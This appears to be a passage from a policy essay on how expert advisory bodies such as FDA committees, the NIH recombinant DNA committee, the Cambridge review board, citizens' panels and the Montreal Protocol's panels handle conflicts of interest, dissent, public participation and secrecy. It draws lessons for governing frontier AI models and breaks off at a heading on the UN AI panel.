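Pham-Kanter (2014), the largest study of FDA advisers' financial interests, covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support the drug than members with no ties, but members with ties to both that company and its competitors were not. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the probability of supporting the drug at 52 per cent for members overall, 63 per cent for those with ties only to that company, and 84 per cent for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company.

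An adviser with ties to one company may feel loyal to it, while a consultant to the whole industry has less reason to favour any one company. But companies also choose their advisers, and a doctor who already believes in a drug is more likely to accept a seat on its maker's board and would probably have voted for it anyway. The study cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a regulator that wants a fresh judgement of a product should not ask the maker's own advisers.

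*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed eighteen studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties affected their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at meetings. Those with financial ties were far more likely to praise the product under review.

Biased votes also seldom decide the outcome, but the exceptions can be important. *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) reports a study of 221 meetings in which no result would have changed if the members with conflicts of interest had not voted. In 2005, for example, a committee considered whether Vioxx and two related painkillers should be on sale. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that 93 per cent of votes by members who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56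 per cent of votes by members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended against two of the three drugs.

### Recusal and the loss of expertise

American law generally bars members of federal advisory committees from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Members must declare such interests before each meeting. The agency can then exclude them from the matter, or grant a waiver if it decides that the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. A separate procedure covers relationships that only appear to create a conflict, such as a close friendship with someone at a company affected by the matter.

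GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined seventeen meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting, recused members 15 times in total (about 3 per cent of invitations), granted one waiver and allowed seven people with the appearance of a conflict of interest to take part. The FDA had still not finalised its guidance on these decisions more than thirteen years after Congress required it, so outsiders cannot check whether the decisions were right.

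Conflict-of-interest rules also miss some ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38 per cent of 234 meetings, at least one member representing patients or the public was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the group's donors included the company under review. An AI committee with seats for civil society would need to ask who funds its members' organisations as well as who pays the members.

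Some experts argue that strict exclusion does more harm than good, because the people who know most about a product have usually worked with the industry. The best evidence is *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, which found that the law Congress passed in 2007 to limit conflicts led to a sharp drop in FDA advisers' average expertise and, unexpectedly, to more votes for approval. An earlier study by the same researchers, the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), found no significant difference between the votes of experts with and without industry ties. Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the institute's board of overseers, which is a reason to read that result carefully but not to dismiss it. Public Citizen, which favours strict rules, mentions a meeting on a diabetes drug's heart risks that had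 no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

Suppose that, in the nine-member example, a financial tie raises one member's chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model from 30 to 41 per cent, about the gap that Pham-Kanter found. Under majority voting, the committee's chance of wrongly approving the model rises from 9.9 to 11.4 per cent. Replacing that member with an unconflicted person who is wrong 40 per cent of the time lowers it only to 11.2 per cent. But if the member would approve anything the company made, the committee's chance of error is 19 per cent, and with three such members it is 58 per cent. Small ties may be worth tolerating to keep a member with rare knowledge, but a current job at the company, a large shareholding in it or a seat on its advisory board is not.

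A committee can bar people with conflicts of interest from voting and still hear their evidence. An AI committee could question a developer's staff and then ask them to leave before it deliberates, much as American crash investigators do with manufacturers' engineers. It could also search harder for members without ties to developers. GAO found in 2008 that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to recruit advisers and might have eased its shortage of them by looking more widely.

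The EU's rules for its Scientific Panel are fairly strict. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publicly declare their interests. This protects the panel from the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it also means that members must learn about unreleased models from people outside the panel, which makes the panel's limited rights to obtain evidence a bigger problem.

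### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

A cardiologist on an FDA committee has qualifications that other cardiologists recognise, but AI risk draws on several fields and has no equivalent qualification. A machine learning researcher may understand how a model was trained without knowing whether its advice would help someone grow a virus, while a virologist could judge the advice but might not notice that the model was withholding information. The study of simultaneous voting found that FDA discussions were broader when members came from more professions, which supports reserving seats for different specialities.

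People who have studied the subject disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who expect disaster may be more likely to choose a career in AI risk. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions about the next few years, and that skill may not carry over to events without precedent.

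Someone who has spent a decade warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, has a reputation at stake. Whoever appoints the panel can therefore influence its conclusions through the choice of members, without breaking any rule on financial conflicts. Excluding everyone with a published opinion would leave few people who had thought seriously about the question. It is better to appoint people who disagree, and to let several institutions nominate them. The FDA commissioner, by contrast, has recently hand-picked panels, including one on menopause treatments. Zuckerman (2025), in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, complained that these panels lacked diversity of opinion. FDA officials told GAO that such panels fall outside the federal law on advisory committees.

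Changing the type of expert does not reliably help either. Canen and Iaryczower simulated replacing FDA advisers with government scientists or with researchers from leading institutions, and found that the effect varied by committee. Cutting the time for discussion, by contrast, was generally very harmful.

### Consensus and recorded dissent

A committee can also avoid a vote by discussing a text until every member accepts it, as is done for international climate reports. Ministers and companies find a united committee harder to ignore. But members may reach agreement by removing whatever the most reluctant member disliked, and readers of the final text cannot tell how serious the doubts were.

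The size of a majority is useful information that a minister misses if told only that the committee approved a model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the nine independent experts vote. The chance that it is safe is 70 per cent after a vote of five to four in its favour, and about 99 per cent after a vote of seven to two.

A unanimous vote may be less reliable than a split one. If all nine members rely on the same test half the time, a unanimous approval is right only about 71 per cent of the time, because nearly all unanimous votes occur when the members share the test. A seven-to-two vote is still about 99 per cent reliable, because the members only split when they judge independently. Real committees never fit this model exactly, but a regulator who receives a unanimous opinion should still ask how many separate pieces of evidence support it.

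The European medicines committee seeks consensus. If it cannot reach one, its opinion must give the majority's position along with the dissenting positions and the reasons for them. This gives dissenters less reason to block the text or to give in. The hydrogen bomb committee's two annexes of 1949 likewise made it easier to see where its members differed. The main drawback of recording dissent is that a government or company can quote whichever side it prefers.

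Recorded dissent is also useful when a minority has noticed a danger that the majority missed. The EU's Scientific Panel needs a majority of its 60 members to send an alert, although an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider the risk. Missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would waste a few weeks of officials' time. Letting 20 members send an alert would better reflect that difference, provided the panel also published how many members disagreed. Twenty members can already support a request for a company's documents.

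## Public participation and published reasons

Even a committee that chooses its members well, votes sensibly and records its disagreements may be answering a question that is not technical. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but they aren't trained to judge how much of that risk other people should have to bear.

Suppose biologists agree that a new laboratory has a one in a million chance each year of starting an outbreak that would kill 1,000 people nearby, and that its research will probably save ten lives a year around the world. The expected loss is 0.001 deaths a year, far fewer than the lives the research would probably save. But the neighbours would bear nearly all the risk and receive very little of the benefit. They might reasonably refuse to accept the laboratory, and more data about bacteria would not settle the disagreement.

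Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, thinks the technical and moral questions are even harder to separate than this. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), she argues that governments now mostly ask experts about problems that no single discipline covers, so experts have to supply judgement as well as facts. Other scientists can check the facts, but the judgement needs a different kind of accountability. She thinks this requires a legitimate advisory body as well as good data and unbiased members.

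Advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy as they work, according to Jasanoff in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*. Jasanoff (1992) describes how, in 1989, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the agency's outside science board to check a staff ranking of 31 environmental problems. The board's committee of 45 experts admitted that "subjective values always will—and should—influence the ranking". People still received the report as a scientific reassessment of the agency's priorities, largely because an independent scientific body had written it. Politicians can also shift questions from science to policy, as when President George W. Bush in 2004 described stem cell research as a matter of ethics, where scientists had less claim to decide.

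Jasanoff makes a good case that experts' advice contains value judgements, but this does not show that other people would judge better. A legislature can settle some of the value questions first, as the British Parliament did with its fourteen-day limit on embryo research. That is difficult when a technology is new and nobody knows which questions it will raise. This was true of genetic engineering in the 1970s, when a scientists' committee and a citizens' panel considered the same research within months of each other.

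### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared this might create a new disease or spread antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee, which NIH did that October.

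In February 1975 Berg and his colleagues held an invitation-only meeting on recombinant DNA research at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They invited people who were doing or planning such research, together with experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 21 came from the press, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Participants voted by show of hands on each part of a draft statement. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed if the precautions matched the risk, though they thought a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt yet.

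The scientists had voluntarily paused their own work, which was unusual and to their credit. But many of those who voted to resume it wanted to do the experiments, and nobody represented the people living near the laboratories.

The NIH committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, held its first meeting immediately after Asilomar. When it published draft rules that summer, most people who wrote in said they were too lax. The committee appointed a new drafting group, and in December 1975 it voted line by line on three competing versions. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then insisted on a public hearing, which the law did not require and many scientists resented, as he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

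NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks and protective clothing. Riskier experiments also needed biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

### How grants gave the committee force

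The committee only advised NIH's director, and the guidelines were not law. But most of the scientists concerned depended on federal grants, which NIH could withhold. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow the same rules (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

In December 1977 NIH stopped Charles Thomas, a Harvard Medical School professor, from using his grant for recombinant DNA work because the agency had no safety agreement from him on file. Thomas had sat on the committee that wrote the rules. NIH noticed that the agreement was missing only after an outside group, the Environmental Defense Fund, asked it to investigate, as The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported.

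The conditions also applied to research the government had not paid for. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put recombinant genes into patients with severe blood diseases in Israel and Italy. He had no permission from UCLA or NIH, and he had not told the Israeli authorities that the genes were recombinant. He used non-federal money for the experiments themselves, but the guidelines covered all such work at any institution that received NIH support. NIH withheld $162,283 from him and put conditions on his other grants, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*.

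Private companies had no grants to lose. Fredrickson counted twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, with proposals ranging from licences to a complete moratorium. None passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and supporters disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies used their existing powers to make private laboratories comply. But Johnson, writing in 1982, described most companies' compliance as voluntary. Companies also had a reason to avoid the committee, because NIH could give only limited protection to trade secrets they showed it.

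Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as those companies because they raise most of their money privately. A government could still attach conditions to its contracts with them, but a developer could refuse the contract.

### Wider membership and looser rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months, but they barely changed for two and a half years because they contained no procedure for changing them and every proposed change led to a dispute about process. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

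New guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and required NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, took over from NIH's director the job of appointing members and added fourteen people, six of whom were not biologists. Berg and other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the issues. Fredrickson had doubts too, but he came to think the lay members and the new chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, had reduced the political tension.

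The wider committee did not obstruct the science. In 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with the common laboratory strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In 1981 the committee voted to exempt work with that strain. Two biologists then proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. No recombinant organism caused an epidemic, and the lack of trouble as the rules loosened suggests the original fears were exaggerated.

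The committee later reviewed proposals to put foreign genes into patients. Steven Rosenberg, who led the first approved trial, recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee split over the trial in 1988. NIH's director refused to act without unanimity. After receiving more data, the committee approved it by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate, and the first patient had to wait until May 1989.

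However, the FDA held the legal power to approve such treatments, so the committee duplicated part of the FDA's work. In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee, then kept it in a smaller form without the power to approve individual experiments. A patient's death in a 1999 trial brought closer scrutiny for a time. From 2016 the committee reviewed only unusual proposals, about 1 per cent of the total, and in 2019 NIH stopped convening it to review proposals (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). Its successor discussed new biotechnologies but did not review individual trials. It held its last meeting in September 2025, after the government decided to close it.

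Gene therapy had become familiar enough for ordinary regulators to handle its safety. But Finch and Gostin point out that the FDA has no power to weigh concerns about values, such as those raised by transplanting animal organs into people. The American government closed its public forum for such questions without saying clearly what would replace it.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

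On the evening NIH issued its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard was planning a special laboratory for this research. After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

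Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would compete to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones who disagreed and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He appointed residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor who ran a business. The city's health commissioner chaired the group, and one member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, the field that Fredrickson thought the federal rules had neglected.

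The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. It met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. In December 1976 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with some additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci proposed a total ban instead and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's plan on 7 February 1977.

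The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several requirements to the federal rules:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a representative of its technicians and a community member whom the city had approved.
- Every P3 experiment had to use weakened bacteria.
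- Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to check whether any had survived in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses among them.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. The city could fine an offender $200 a day and close the laboratory.
- Nobody could do the most hazardous experiments in Cambridge at all. If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city committee had to approve it before the lower level applied.

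The ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, which had about 100,000 people. Companies had to obey it too, which closed a gap in the rules that Congress had left open.

Scientists on opposite sides of the dispute praised the board. The biologist George Wald, a leading opponent of the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement", according to The Harvard Crimson. Its members had shown that people without research training could understand a difficult subject given enough time. Cambridge Day notes that the supporters of the research made the more polished case. They also had the better evidence, but a panel could easily mistake a polished case for a well-supported one. AI companies can afford polished presentations, so a citizens' panel on AI should have money to hire its own advisers and pay critics to prepare their case.

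The board also represented only Cambridge, although an epidemic would have spread beyond the city and patients elsewhere stood to gain from the research. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the rules, with each town setting its own. This would be a worse problem for AI, since a model's users and possible victims may live anywhere.

### Did public review help the local industry?

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology, connect this with the board's work. They argue that public participation was essential for building trust and that the ordinance gave universities and new companies a framework in which to thrive.

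There is some direct evidence that the board built trust. The council, which had split five to four over a temporary moratorium, voted nine to nothing for permanent rules, and the mayor, who had wanted a ban, accepted them. Companies could also find out from the rules, before building anything, what the city would require. When companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA, the council could reactivate the same board to study the question (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

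The evidence that it caused the industry's growth is much weaker. Cambridge had Harvard and MIT, and some of America's best research hospitals and many investors were just across the river. Several professors founded companies and wanted to stay near their laboratories. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and Congress let universities own inventions that came from federal grants. Much of the industry's growth in the city came decades later. The Swiss company Novartis chose Cambridge for its research headquarters only in 2002.

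Aidinoff and Kaiser mention similar civic reviews in Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego. San Diego became a large biotechnology centre, but Bloomington did not. Genentech, the industry's first great success, grew in South San Francisco, which is not on their list. A public review was therefore not enough to create a local biotechnology industry, and probably not necessary either.

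The board's plan helped local companies compared with the ban that Vellucci wanted, but compared with no intervention by the city, it delayed researchers by at least six months and gave them some extra work. Any benefit over no intervention came from preventing a later and angrier dispute. That benefit could have been large, but nobody can measure it.

### What published reasons do

Most people affected by a decision will never sit on a panel, but they can still judge the decision if the body publishes its reasons. Fredrickson went further than most officials in publishing them. Under him, NIH published more than 4,000 pages of letters, drafts and hearings on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978.

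Published reasons help outsiders find mistakes. The committee published its draft rules in 1975, so critics could object to particular precautions before NIH adopted them. If a committee announces only its decision, critics have to guess which assumption to dispute.

Reasons also make an appeal more useful. When Cline challenged the loss of his grant, the Departmental Appeals Board could read a detailed report of what he had done, which rules applied and how NIH's advisers had reached their recommendations. NIH had sent him a draft of the report for comment. The board could check whether NIH had enough information and had treated him fairly without repeating the scientific assessment, and it upheld the penalty.

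Published decisions can become precedent, as Meta's Oversight Board intends with its rulings on posts. Applicants can then predict how a body will treat a similar case, and complain if it treats them worse. Fredrickson noted that Britain let its rules on recombinant DNA grow out of individual cases, while the Americans wrote a long code and then struggled to revise it. The British method is attractive for AI because a detailed rule may be out of date within a year. It requires the body to explain each decision well enough for others to apply the same reasoning.

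Openness also has drawbacks. In the 1970s companies repeatedly took the EPA to court over its decisions that certain chemicals caused cancer, and the agency responded by explaining its assumptions in more detail. It had seven principles for identifying such chemicals in 1972 and seventeen by 1975, and by 1985 a White House office had written thirty-one. Jasanoff found that the added detail did not end the disputes, because opponents could attack each newly stated assumption. The agency had more success when it combined published reasoning with outside review. After manufacturers argued that new studies made formaldehyde look safer, a special panel judged that the studies needed more confirmation, and the agency's cautious position held.

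Publicity can also make experts less candid. The Asilomar organisers recorded every session but promised participants that the tapes were only for the archive. A reasonable compromise is to let members deliberate in private and then publish the decision, the evidence behind it and any dissent.

### When the findings are dangerous

Publishing some evidence could help an attacker. A report explaining exactly how a model assisted with a biological weapon would justify refusing a licence, but it would also be a set of instructions. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, shortly after the discovery of fission. Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject, and some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. He then proposed that they submit papers to journals as usual, to record who had been first, and that the editors hold back the dangerous ones.

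Some journals agreed to withhold fission papers, but Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists noticed the papers' disappearance from the main American journal, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government to act. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by publishing full reports on most models and nothing on one. It would reveal less if it published a short report in the same format for every model and kept the technical details in a confidential annex.

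After the Second World War, American law made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. This did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project, from building its own bombs. Secrecy also made it hard for scientists accused of disloyalty to defend themselves, because their lawyers often could not see the evidence. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some secrets deserved protection, and secrecy may well have slowed other countries that had no spies. The worst abuses arose because the officials who made the decisions also controlled who could see the evidence.

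An AI body could reduce that danger by giving a second group, such as a court or a legislative committee, access to everything it withholds, and by setting a date to review each secret. The reasons for most decisions need little secrecy. A regulator can say that a model gave substantial help with a weapon, how testers measured that help, and how much risk the law allows, without describing the weapon.

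### What citizens' panels on AI have decided

Several governments, companies and charities have asked ordinary people about AI, usually by choosing them at random or to reflect the wider population.

| Panel | Who took part | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 members of the public, who followed events around the government's AI safety summit | Recommendations to government, industry and others |
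| Meta's community forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Opinions on how chatbots should behave |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, voting online | Principles for training an experimental model |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 residents, over three weekends | Messages to Belgian and European politicians |

None of these panels could block a model or require a reply. The Belgian panel began work after European negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act. Anthropic's exercise came closest to changing a product, though the company decided which principles to keep. It trained a model on the principles that participants favoured, and in 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disabled people, to the principles for its commercial models.

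The Cambridge board was also only advisory, but it had much more influence because the universities could not start the disputed experiments while it was working and the elected council had to vote at the end. Legislators could give a panel on AI the same advantages. They might give a few dozen randomly chosen citizens several months and paid advisers to recommend how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept from a new model, and promise a recorded vote on the recommendation. Experts would still judge individual models against that limit, since citizens would have little to add on test results and four months per model would be far too slow.

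## Expert authority across national borders

A national legislature can promise to vote on an expert panel's recommendation and then pass it into law. No legislature or court can bind every country, so an international expert body needs another source of authority. Governments may agree in a treaty to a procedure that turns its findings into obligations. Countries or companies that ignore the body may lose access to a market, as with the international accounting standards. Without either of these, the body depends on its reputation, which can make its findings embarrassing to reject.

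### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses all of these and is the strongest case of expert influence across borders. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise and destroy this ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. At first the protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Every member of the UN has since joined.

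The negotiators expected the science to change, so they included a way to tighten the limits without a new treaty. Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an "adjustment" works as follows:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available technology.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposal for a tighter limit to all members at least six months before they meet.
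3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
4. The change binds every member, including any that opposed it, six months after the UN sends formal notice.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. Members adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and most of it was due to bind every member on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Article 2(9) contains no right to opt out, although *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* mentions one. A government that rejected an adjustment would have to leave the treaty, which takes a year. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

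By 2018 the members had made adjustments at seven meetings. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000 instead of halving it, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant government less to gain by holding out.

The treaty also pressures countries to join by restricting trade with non-members. Since 1990 members have had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and since 1993 exports to them, unless the non-member meets the treaty's limits anyway. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, reports that many people consider these restrictions the treaty's "real teeth". Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them switch.

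### The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel

Of the treaty's three expert panels, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has the most direct effect on decisions, because it judges whether industries can manage without a chemical. It has about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from developing countries, according to the *TEAP Primer* from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. Governments nominate the members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time, but members serve unpaid, as individuals, and may not take instructions from governments or companies. Five committees of about 20 experts each work under the panel on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression.

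The committees work by consensus and must record minority views. The main panel can comment on a committee's report but cannot rewrite it before governments see it. The panel can also dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote. Neither the panel nor its committees may recommend policy. For example, they can estimate the amount of a chemical that hospitals need, but they cannot say how quickly a country should phase it out.

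Industry experts may sit on the committees. Their membership gave governments knowledge they lacked, but the experts' advice could suffer when their industry opposed a ban. Gareau notes, however, that CFC producers could not sit on the main panel.

### Exemptions for asthma inhalers

Once the phase-out date for a chemical has passed, nobody may produce it unless the members grant an exemption, so the applicant must justify the need for it, as in a licensing system. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) sets out the test. An essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and it must have no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. Applicants must also take every affordable step to reduce their use and emissions, and existing stocks must be too small or too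 impure to meet the need.

A company has to persuade its own government to submit the request on its behalf by 31 January. The relevant committee's advice is due by 30 April, a working group of governments considers it in the summer, and the annual meeting decides in the autumn. By 2005 the panel had backed only four kinds of use, including asthma inhalers and some work on the Space Shuttle's rocket motors. It had declined to back refrigerator servicing.

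Inhalers used CFCs to spray out the medicine. Russia asked for 212 tonnes of CFCs for 2014, while its manufacturers were still converting to another propellant. In May 2013 the medical committee recommended only 106 tonnes, enough for six months. Russia and a UN agency then supplied more information. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels* records that additional imported CFC-free inhalers would not go on the list of free medicines that many poor patients relied on. The committee concluded that a six-month supply might put patients at risk and recommended the full 212 tonnes, but it wanted Russia to use existing stockpiles before anyone made more CFCs. The governments approved the request that October.

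The exemption covered one year, so Russia would have had to make its case again the next year. Annual review kept exemptions from becoming permanent as alternatives improved. The first CFC-free inhaler for a common asthma drug went on sale in Britain in 1994, but many patients in poorer countries could not afford the new versions. UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010) found that inhaler makers worldwide used about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs in 2009, and that by 2010 Russia and the United States were the only developed countries that had not finished switching.

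### Was the ozone problem unusually easy?

The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that countries had phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

How much credit the experts deserve is less clear. According to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, most experts now think it was a fortunate case in which science, industry and politics aligned. A few large companies made most CFCs, and *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* notes that CFCs were just one of their many products. Gareau argues that the treaty was probably the best outcome the big producers could have hoped for. They could afford to develop substitutes, which earned up to ten times as much as CFCs, while smaller competitors struggled. By 1989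 the three smallest American producers had new owners.

But the producers responded to scientific findings as well as profits. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, was still telling the US Senate that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

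Methyl bromide was a harder case because American growers, who used this pesticide to sterilise the soil for strawberries and tomatoes, had no cheap substitute. Members agreed to end most uses in developed countries by 2005 but allowed exemptions under a looser test, which a grower could meet by showing that losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt the market. Gareau says that experts with links to the industry disagreed about whether the alternatives worked, and that the United States threatened in 2003 to leave the treaty.

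The procedure still worked for methyl bromide, though slowly. According to UNEP Ozone Secretariat summaries, controlled uses fell 92 per cent, from about 64,420 tonnes in 1991 to 5,187 in 2011. Developed countries requested 116 exemptions in 2005 and five in 2013. In 2013 the committee cut an American request for strawberry fields from about 374 tonnes to 277, and refused to support another for a third of a tonne to treat fresh dates. The availability of substitutes therefore explains much of why CFCs were phased out so quickly, but probably not all of the treaty's effect.

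### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Every five to seven years, hundreds of volunteer scientists review the published research and write a set of long reports. Governments then approve each report's summary line by line, in meetings that can last a week or more. Any government can object to a sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

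Governments find it hard to dismiss conclusions that their own delegates have approved, and the reports have given climate negotiators a common set of facts for decades. But approval takes time and sometimes removes useful information. In 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary. Those figures might have affected arguments about which countries should do the most. Governments also control the timetable, and they met twice in 2025 without agreeing when the next reports should appear.

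The climate panel has no decision power, and no procedure like the ozone adjustment turns its findings into obligations. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own emissions target. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the panel's report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Replacing fossil fuels is far harder than replacing CFCs, so this difference doesn't show that the ozone panels were better designed.

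### The atomic plan of 1946

Governments once discussed giving an international body much more power than either of these panels has. In March 1946, an American group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, leaving countries with safer activities such as medical research. The group doubted that inspection alone would work, because a country could turn a peaceful plant to military use. But if only the authority could mine uranium, inspectors who found anyone else doing so would need no further proof of a violation.

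The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN that June, adding that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The UN's atomic inspectors, who began work a decade later, had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

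The Soviet Union was already trying to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan. But accepting these terms would have meant stopping while it was behind and trusting an authority in which the Americans and their allies had most of the votes.

### The UN panel on AI

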